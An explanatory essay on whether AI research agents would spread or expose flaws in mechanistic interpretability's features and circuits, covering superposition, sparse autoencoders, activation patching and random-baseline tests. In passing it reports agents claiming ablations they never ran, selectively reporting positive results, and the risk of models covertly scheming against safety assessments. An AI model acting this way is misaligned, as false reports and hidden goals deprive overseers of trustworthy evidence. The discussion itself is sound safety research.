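# Could automated research find the flaws in interpretability's features and circuits faster?

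## How interpretability divides a network into features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal computations. Engineers design the training process without specifying what the network will learn, so a finished language model is a very large set of numbers without documentation. To explain those numbers, researchers first have to divide them into parts. The field's basic units, called its ontology, are mainly features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). A circuit is a group of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

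The division of a network into features and circuits may be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as three steps: split the network into components, describe what each component does, and test the descriptions. A bad split can go unnoticed even when researchers describe the components carefully. Language models now do much of the describing, and some also plan and run experiments. They might produce more results that rely on a bad split, or they might find the flaw sooner than people would. Which is more likely depends a good deal on the kind of flaw, and therefore on how researchers get from raw activations to a list of features.

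### Superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Researchers call the entries of this vector neurons where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately.

The obvious way to divide a network is to treat each neuron as representing one property. This works in parts of some vision networks, where certain neurons respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

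The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

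*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length 1, at 120° to the other two: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' directions. The value read back for a feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, with any negative result replaced by zero (an operation called ReLU).

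| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, but when two are active it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active they cancel, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, so storing a third feature rarely causes errors. If each is active on half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time.

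The example also yields polysemantic neurons. The first coordinate is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to three unrelated things. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that there is superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles and both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

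### Sparse autoencoders

If the hypothesis is right, the features of a real network are directions that nobody has listed, and there are more of them than entries in the activation vector. To find them, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and collect the activation vectors $x$ from one place in the model.
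2. An encoder turns each $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$, most of them zero. There is one number for each entry of a learned dictionary.
3. Each dictionary entry also has a direction $d_j$. A decoder rebuilds the vector from the active entries: $x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j$ (plus a constant).
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss small, on average over the collected vectors:

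$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent. Latents are part of the SAE, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to a single feature of the network under study. The number of latents active on an input is called L0. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the loss penalizes the sum of the $z_j$ rather than L0 because a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest $z_j$.

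In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Here $x$ has 2,304 entries and the dictionary has 73,728 latents, and they allowed between 80 and 320 latents to be active on an average token.

The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

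Explained variance is 1 when the SAE rebuilds every vector perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average vector each time. The formula contains $\hat{x}$ but not the true features, so a dictionary can score 1 without finding them. In the earlier plane with three features, a dictionary of four latents that point right, left, up and down rebuilds every point exactly, but only one of the four matches a feature. The sparsity penalty is meant to rule out such dictionaries, and here it does. The penalty for feature 2 is 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 in the wrong dictionary (half a step left, most of a step up) and 1 in the right one. Whether sparsity also favors the right dictionary in a real network is an empirical question, and a good part of the dispute about SAEs depends on the answer.

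Reconstruction is also far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. When the SAE's output replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### Circuits and activation patching

Features describe what a network represents at some point, and circuits are supposed to describe how it uses that information. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the routes by which information passes between them.

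In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this type, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. To get the right answer, it is enough to find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

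Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that fit this procedure. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. One group of heads marks "John" as a repeat. Another group uses this mark to direct attention away from both occurrences of "John". The "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

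The evidence for such a claim comes from activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites part of a network's activations during a run and measures how the output changes. Here the researcher first runs the model on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and saves a given head's output. The researcher then runs the Mary sentence again, replaces that head's output with the saved values, and lets the later layers recompute. The researcher measures the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", subtracting the second from the first. In the intact model, this gap averaged 3.56 across sentences of this type. If it shrinks a lot, the head was carrying information that the task needs. Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version, path patching, which changes only what one component passes along chosen routes.

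Patching gives much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it detects only what differs between the two inputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is", which can reveal the components that separate Rome from Paris but will miss those that establish that the answer is a city. Networks also compensate for damage. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, "backup" heads that had been doing little took over their work, so an important component can look unimportant when it is removed. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published did better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding of their tests.

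The nodes in that circuit are whole attention heads. In more recent work, the nodes are often latents from an SAE or a related method. This makes the diagrams easier to read, but any flaws in the dictionary of latents carry over to the circuit. SAEs split activations, while a rival family of methods, parameter decomposition, splits the weights that produce them.

### How a language model labels a latent

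An SAE finds directions but does not label them. A single layer can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so language models label them using a method that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023.

One model, the explainer, writes the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), it receives the ten texts on which the latent is most active, with the active tokens highlighted, and describes the pattern in one or two sentences. The label might be "Python code that reads or writes files". A scorer, which may be another model or a second call to the same one, then receives the label and other texts and predicts where the latent will be active. The label scores higher when these predictions are closer to the real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares this method, called simulation, with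 two simpler ones. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole text activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent is active.

The score depends partly on the scorer model. In that comparison, larger scorers gave the same explanations higher scores, while better explainers soon stopped raising scores. A more basic limit is that the test measures when a latent is active, not whether the network uses it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, top-activating examples often suggest plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from "some decoder can extract this from the activations" to "this account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to", and a good label score belongs near the lowest level.

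A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs them with tools and writes up the results. Unlike in this routine, nobody fixes the steps in advance. An agent could suspect that the file-handling latent isn't specific to Python, write some Java that opens a file, run the model on it and change the label. The FeatureExplainer agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) works similarly. It can execute Python code, and it has tools to generate, refine and rank hypotheses about a latent. None of its listed tools trains a new SAE or swaps in another dictionary, so it can repeatedly revise the description of a latent but not the latent itself.

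### Three different errors

Sharkey and colleagues take a failed test to mean that either the description or the decomposition needs work. The decomposition can fail in two different ways, so there are three kinds of error, and a method that catches one may be no help in finding the others.

The mildest flaw is a wrong label on a latent that does correspond to a feature. For example, an explainer might label a latent "Python" when its feature is "code that handles files", because all ten examples happened to be in Python. Testing the label on more varied texts reveals the mistake, and rewriting the label fixes it.

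A dictionary artifact is a latent, or a pattern among latents, that comes from the SAE's training rather than the network under study. The standard example is absorption, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with a latent for words that start with S. On the word "short", an accurate dictionary would need two active latents, one for the initial letter and one for the word. Training can lower the sparsity penalty by folding the S direction into the "short" latent, so that the general latent is active on words starting with S, except "short". The sparsity penalty picked out the right dictionary in the plane, but here it favors a wrong one. Better labeling does not help and may do harm, because the label "starts with S, except for 'short'" would score well and make the exception look like a fact about the network. To catch an artifact, a researcher needs a comparison from outside the dictionary,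 such as a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a named property from the activations) or a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same between two such runs.

The third error is choosing the wrong kind of unit. Shi and colleagues mention a network that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve in its activations. An SAE uses only straight directions, so it can cover the curve with several latents, each for a short stretch. A label such as "about 40 characters into the line" could be accurate, score well and recur in every retraining, but no entry in the dictionary would represent the whole curve, which is the structure worth knowing about. Arithmetic may be similar, since Barez and colleagues suggest that operations like "add 3" or "rotate this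 vector" describe some computations more naturally than any list of features does.

The field has no agreed definition of a feature, so it is hard to say what would make a division into features right. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third, though they conceded that it was slightly circular and advised against settling on a definition too early. To show that features are the wrong unit, a critic therefore needs a rival decomposition and a standard, acceptable to both sides, by which the rival does better.

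## Why automation might multiply a mistake, and why it might expose it

Showing that features are the wrong unit could take years, and research that relies on features continues in the meantime. Research agents will speed that research up. The amplification worry is that they will multiply work built on a flawed ontology faster than anyone corrects the flaw. The argument has four premises:

1. Some part of the present ontology is wrong in a way that matters.
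2. Agents take the ontology as given, because the tools and benchmarks they work with already use it.
3. Agents produce results much faster than people do.
4. Most checks on those results rely on the same ontology, or on human reviewers who can't keep up, so correction does not speed up to match.

It follows that the amount of work resting on the mistake grows, and people's confidence in it probably grows too.

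In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) defend something like the opening premise of this argument, blaming the field's lack of results on "a flawed foundational assumption". Their criticism is of the field itself, whoever does the research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) illustrates the claim that agents inherit the ontology. In each of its 20 tasks, an agent searches a fixed dictionary of more than 131,000 latents for one that matches a given concept. An agent could do this perfectly without learning whether the dictionary is any good.

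Barez and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They warn that a model that writes explanations can repeat its systematic errors on every feature it analyzes, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another. Models may also report positive results selectively, which makes a pipeline look more rigorous than it is. And if developers use automated interpretability to improve the same models that later do the interpreting, scores could rise without understanding improving. But these warnings are mostly about wrong explanations, and the paper treats the choice of units as a separate open question.

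In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write about science in general and only imply the worry about interpretability. They compare AI-based prediction to epicycles, the small circles that astronomers added to the planets' paths around the Earth whenever observations disagreed with the model. The resulting Earth-centered model was about as accurate as its Sun-centered rival, which won because it was simpler. AI that improves a wrong theory's predictions may keep that theory in use for longer.

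Similarly, a larger SAE dictionary would approximate the line-length curve more closely and improve reconstruction, even though straight directions would still be the wrong unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of six scientific fields in which papers that used AI were more likely to solve known problems within existing paradigms than to pose new ones. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because scientists who already have a well-defined problem and plenty of data find AI more useful.

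### Many results that share one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why a large number of new results might not reveal a mistake. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence about whether the next one is safe. People or agents then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest.

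Automation might multiply a mistake partly because nobody can measure the property of interest directly. It would be reckless to put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests or probes of the model's activations. Someone has to judge how far a good result on a stand-in is evidence of the real property, and human judgment on such questions is unreliable.

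The other reason is correlated evidence. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks very small. But if they all depend on one assumption about how such models work, an error in that assumption undermines all ten. Each paper can be correct within its stated uncertainty and the total can still mislead. In interpretability, the agent might search the same SAE dictionary for all ten papers and find no latent for deception each time. The papers would show that the dictionary has no such latent, which is a much weaker claim than that the network has no mechanism for deception.

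Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents:

- Copies of an agent share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Some of an agent's errors are unlike a person's. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tip off the model it is testing.
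- With more papers to combine, the connections between them are harder to trace.

They also expect agents to start inventing their own metrics. If that happens, a flaw in one metric would carry over into all the research that optimizes for it.

Later research usually catches errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They don't think alignment research can rely on it, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

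That argument is strong for decisions that allow no second chance, but most interpretability research leaves some time for correction, because a false claim about a latent does little harm until someone relies on it to approve a model. Bowkis and colleagues also list a shared interpretability technique among the sources of correlation that are easy to identify. A reviewer can find every result that uses a particular dictionary and discount them together. It is much harder to notice an assumption common to all dictionaries, such as that features are straight directions.

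### The reply

The case for optimism consists of three claims:

1. Agents can make many more attempts at refutation than people can.
2. They can therefore expose artifacts sooner, before much other work relies on them.
3. They can build rival decompositions and compare them on a scale that no human group could afford.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes the best general argument for the first two in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to improve a number. The second, which he calls normal science, relies on experiments or proofs, and people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy, which relies only on thinking and arguing, and where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith counts interpretability experiments as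 normal science. In some ways they are easier than experiments in biology, because researchers can inspect and change anything inside a model and the experiments run at computer speed.

His next step, which matters more here, is to argue that if agents can do reliable experimental work, they can test the methods people use to judge other research. For example, one agent could argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, while the experimenter records whether a judge who doesn't know the answer ends up with the truth. Or the experimenter could put subtle mistakes into an argument, find people who can't spot them, and measure whether AI assistance helps.

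The same design would suit interpretability. Researchers could plant known flaws in a dictionary, then count how many an agent finds and how many sound latents it wrongly flags as flawed. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend testing automated pipelines on mechanisms whose explanation is already known and publishing the error rates with the findings.

Carlsmith is less definite about interpretability. He isn't sure how much a huge amount of it would help, though he thinks "plausibly: quite a lot". His examples include a greatly scaled-up version of the circuit analysis that people already do. But that work uses the field's existing concepts, which is what we would expect from agents if the amplification worry is right. Deciding what should count as a feature is also partly conceptual, and conceptual work is what Carlsmith has the least confidence in people's ability to evaluate. So he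 argues that automated experiments can check other research, but only implies that they could correct the field's basic units.

Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports both sides. He calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test a causal claim by intervening on the model. But he thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to trusting their results. Even Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI could help find errors in research if journals and funders reward the effort.

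*Prospects for Alignment Automation* gives the fullest argument for the claim about rival decompositions. It proposes that one agent develop an interpretability method and run it on a model. A separate agent then uses the output to answer questions about the model's behavior, such as how well the model would perform with the best possible prompt. The method scores highly if the second agent answers more accurately, or with less computation, than it can without the method. The first agent never sees the questions used for scoring. The procedure doesn't require the method to produce features or circuits, so in principle it could compare a decomposition of activations with a decomposition of weights on equal terms.

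But an entry could win this competition without finding the right units, just as epicycles predicted the planets' positions well without describing their actual orbits. The proposal gives only a 5% chance that the outcome will be a full decompilation whose parts correspond to the network's own, and a 25% chance that it will be a collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight.

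### What more tests can find

Some arithmetic helps to show how strong the reply is. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the ontology has a flaw, and each independent test has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of $n$ tests exposes it is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 18% for 10 tests and almost 100% for 500. On average, it takes 50 tests to find the flaw. A group that runs ten tests a year would need five years, while agents that run ten a day would need five days.

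The tests do have to be independent. If agents run 500 tests that are really ten ideas repeated 50 times each, the chance drops back to 18%. And the flaw may lie where no available test can detect it. If the probability of that is $b$, the chance of exposing the flaw is

$$(1 - b)\,(1 - 0.98^n)$$

With $b$ = 60%, this never rises above 40%.

| Tests | Chance of exposing the flaw, no blind spot | Chance with a 60% risk of a blind spot |
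|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 7% |
| 100 | 87% | 35% |
| 500 | 99.996% | 40% |

The blind spot also weakens the evidence from tests that find nothing. Suppose someone initially thinks the ontology is 50% likely to be flawed, then learns that 500 tests found no flaw. If they assume that the tests were independent and had no blind spot, the probability of a flaw falls to about 1 in 24,000. If they include the 60% risk of a blind spot, it falls only to 37.5%, and the last 400 tests account for just two percentage points of that drop. This is a small example of the misleading safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because people draw far too much confidence from tests that are each sound.

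Some evidence suggests that real blind spots exist. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), many incompatible explanations of the same behavior can pass the field's strict causal tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model's choice of gendered words might depend on a direct representation of gender or on profession as a proxy for it. Even a thousand replications of the experiment would not distinguish these explanations. Only inputs unlike the original data, for which the two explanations predict different results, can do that.

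Finding flaws that existing tests miss requires a new kind of test, and often a new explanation to test against. Barez and colleagues describe a case in small networks trained on group operations, a generalization of arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025, a third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. Agents that could do this kind of work in weeks would help far more than agents that rerun existing checks.

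### False refutations

More tests also produce more false alarms. In another illustrative example, a dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 500 are artifacts. A test detects 80% of the artifacts (its power) and wrongly flags 5% of the sound latents.

| | Artifacts | Sound latents | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dictionary | 500 | 9,500 | |
| Flags from one test | 400 | 475 | 46% |
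| Flags from two independent tests | 320 | 24 | 93% |

Although the single test seems fairly accurate, more than half of the latents it flags are sound, because sound latents greatly outnumber artifacts. If researchers threw out every flagged latent, they would lose more real features than artifacts. A second test with the same error rates, applied to the 875 flagged latents, would remove most of the false positives, but the two tests together would miss 180 of the 500 artifacts.

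Here too, the result depends on whether the tests' false alarms are independent. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 238 sound latents stay flagged and only 57% of the flags are correct. Two copies of one agent would probably share false alarms like this. The result also depends on how many latents are artifacts. If half were, 94% of a single test's flags would be correct. The same evidence therefore looks much more damning to someone who already distrusts SAEs, which may be one reason the dispute is hard to settle.

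Current agents are imperfect testers. *SAEScientist-Bench* reports that they often misread experimental measurements, which could raise false alarms or hide real faults. Tan found agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that disable a component) when their code contained none.

People can check a sample, however. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random fraction of automated explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones other checks have flagged. Five percent of the 875 flagged latents is 44, enough to notice that about half of the flags are false, as long as the experts can recognize an artifact.

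The same danger applies to discoveries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that when data can't single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the number and complexity of the hypotheses. Agents that search for explanations at scale will therefore produce more spurious ones for the testers to refute.

### What a failed prediction refutes

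Even if an agent's refutation is genuine, it is still unclear what the agent has refuted. For example, suppose a latent is labeled "Python code that reads or writes files", and the agent predicts that switching it off will make the model worse at completing such code. The agent runs the experiment, and the model does just as well as before.

| What might be at fault | How it could explain the result | Follow-up test |
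|---|---|---|
| The label | The latent is about Python's "with" keyword, which is common in file-handling code | Look for activity on "with" statements that have nothing to do with files |
| The tool | Backup components take over when the latent is off, or the agent's code has a bug | Use another kind of intervention and have an independent agent rewrite the code |
| The dictionary | The SAE's training folded part of the file-handling direction into another latent | Compare with a probe or a retrained SAE |
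| The unit | The network does not represent file handling as a direction at all | Build a different decomposition and compare |

The prediction depends on all four being correct, so if it fails, at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

In practice, researchers blame the label when a prediction fails, usually with good reason. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual check of 50 automatic labels, of which 38% failed. Suppose, then, that a label has a 38% chance of being wrong and, purely for illustration, that the tool has a 10% chance of being at fault and the dictionary and the unit 5% each. If these faults are independent and any one of them makes the prediction fail, then after one failure the probability that the label is wrong is 77%. The probability that the unit is wrong has risen from 5% to only 10%.

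If the agent corrects the label and the prediction fails again, the probability that the unit is at fault rises to 27%. If the agent then replaces the tool with a reliable one and the prediction still fails, that probability rises to 51%. If the prediction also fails with a sound dictionary, the unit is the only possible cause left.

Few people would run this whole series for one latent among tens of thousands, but agents could run it for all of them. This is perhaps the best argument for the reply, since a failed prediction is much more useful when someone follows it up. But the series reaches a clear answer only because the example assumes a correct label, a reliable tool and a sound dictionary, and nobody can certify that a real dictionary is sound.

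The reply is therefore strongest for wrong labels. Testing a label on new text is direct and takes little effort, and a false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary rewrite.

The case for automation is weaker for dictionary artifacts, though still fairly good, since probes and retrained SAEs can expose them. But false alarms can lead to real features being discarded, and automating the labor doesn't reduce the computing needed. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders, a relative of SAEs, on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. An agent comparing ten retrained dictionaries would still need the computing time to train them.

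The reply is weakest when the mistake is in the choice of unit. If every available dictionary consists of straight directions, a test within one of them may have almost no chance of exposing that assumption, so running many tests wouldn't help much. An agent can also always respond to an anomaly with a smaller fix, such as rewriting the label, retraining the SAE or adding another latent, much as the astronomers added circles. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists normally treat anomalies this way. The most serious form of the amplification worry is about units, so the reply doesn't answer it well unless agents can also produce good alternative units.

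*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a philosophical way to avoid the problem, called constructive empiricism. Researchers could treat latents as instruments for prediction and control, without claiming that the network itself uses them. Some instruments would work better than others, but there would be no true list of units to get wrong. That attitude is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model's tone. Someone who calls a model safe because its dictionary contains no latent for deception can't adopt it, because they are making a claim about the network.

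## Tests of sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Researchers can partly test whether a dictionary describes the network or only reflects the SAE's training. They replace learned parts with random ones to create a random baseline, then repeat the analysis. A meaningful result should beat this baseline. The meaning of a tie depends on whether the random parts are in the network or in the SAE.

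### Randomizing the network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on four altered versions of the models:

- a version with random weights, drawn from noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
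- a version with random weights that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so that the activations carry no consistent information about the text

A language model labeled 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model tested, scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network, and only the control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction results for the random networks were also mostly closer to those for the trained network than to those for the control.

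The paper's examples help explain why latents from a network that has learned nothing are easy to label. Each of the nine sample latents from random networks is active on a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks", so a scorer can easily predict where it will be active. One is active on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name Hans Christian Andersen, so it tracks a string of letters rather than a concept.

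Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why the SAEs find these latents. One is that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves this sparsity. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse list. The other explanation is that random networks make their activations sparser. In a toy experiment, after both had passed through a small random network, noise was almost as easy to rebuild from a few latents as structured data. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

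On either explanation, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. The network carries information about which token it is processing, and the "papers" latent picks this up. But this trivial fact gets as high a label score as something the network had to learn. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models. Some latents from the trained model had both a wide spread and a good label score, as one would hope to see from a learned concept.

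In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers and others mostly accepted the finding but disputed how much it mattered. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar test on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version produced many single-token latents and others that Anthropic's researchers couldn't interpret, and they concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. The same commenter attributed the similar scores in the new study to single-token latents, and said that an SAE on a random network would not produce, for example, a latent that tracks a token's position. Another commenter blamed the evaluation methods and bet that latents from random networks would be much worse. A more pessimistic commenter suspected that SAEs learn features of the data more than features of the model.

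Later work supports the view that the weakness is largely in the label score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores on a random GPT-2, but the latents didn't recur when SAEs were trained from different random starting points. Retraining therefore reveals instability that the label score doesn't measure, although many latents from trained networks don't recur either.

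A method can also pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes one that finds features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. The method scored 0.80 on a trained Qwen model and 0.61 on a random one, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 features reached the 0.75 cutoff in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, though 11 did in a random Mistral.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

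Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomized the SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent has a random direction that never changes, and training determines only when the latent is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can turn by at most 37° (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction).
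- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate a latent, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the direction.

The tests covered reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents and scored the labels by detection. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and tests how well that latent alone can classify new texts. Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact and leaves others intact. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

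The paper reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline. The fuller results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
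| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across two SAE types, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-latent probing and causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so there may be real differences in some of the other 19. Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore too strong, but the gaps are still small for a comparison between learned parts and random ones. In the second Gemma layer and in Llama, causal editing hardly distinguished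 trained SAEs from baselines, since every score was between 0.48 and 0.54.

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive of the baselines and also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its latents being able to point exactly at a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $w_0$ is almost at right angles to any given feature direction $f$. If the latent turns 37° towards the feature, its new direction is roughly

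$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

and its cosine similarity with the feature is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. That is a lot of room for learning.

When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit further, letting the directions turn by only 18°, which holds the similarity to about 0.3, causal editing still scored 0.68. The score fell to 0.56 when directions of the same kind could not move at all. Learning the directions therefore does raise the score, but crude directions are enough to get most of it, so a score of 0.72 doesn't show whether a dictionary's directions are accurate.

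*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the standard tests and is the closest thing to a detailed reply from an SAE researcher. Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and broke it in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the directions, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. In the other, he randomized the weights but kept the average number of active latents the same.

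| | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The random SAE did worse than the intact one on all six tests in the audit, including the three shown here. This is good evidence that SAE training achieves something these scores can detect. But Chanin warns that someone might mistake a score of 0.74 on sparse probing for a weak but meaningful result.

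The shuffled version also helps explain the results for the frozen decoders. Label scores and sparse probing don't use a latent's direction, so an SAE with random directions can do well on them as long as it can learn when its latents should be active. Causal editing does use the directions, and the fully frozen decoder fell well behind on that test.

However, Chanin found that two of the six tests gave lower scores as training went on when a researcher switched off 500 latents. These two tests measure how cleanly a researcher can remove a concept by switching off latents. Taken at face value, their scores would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

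### Planted features

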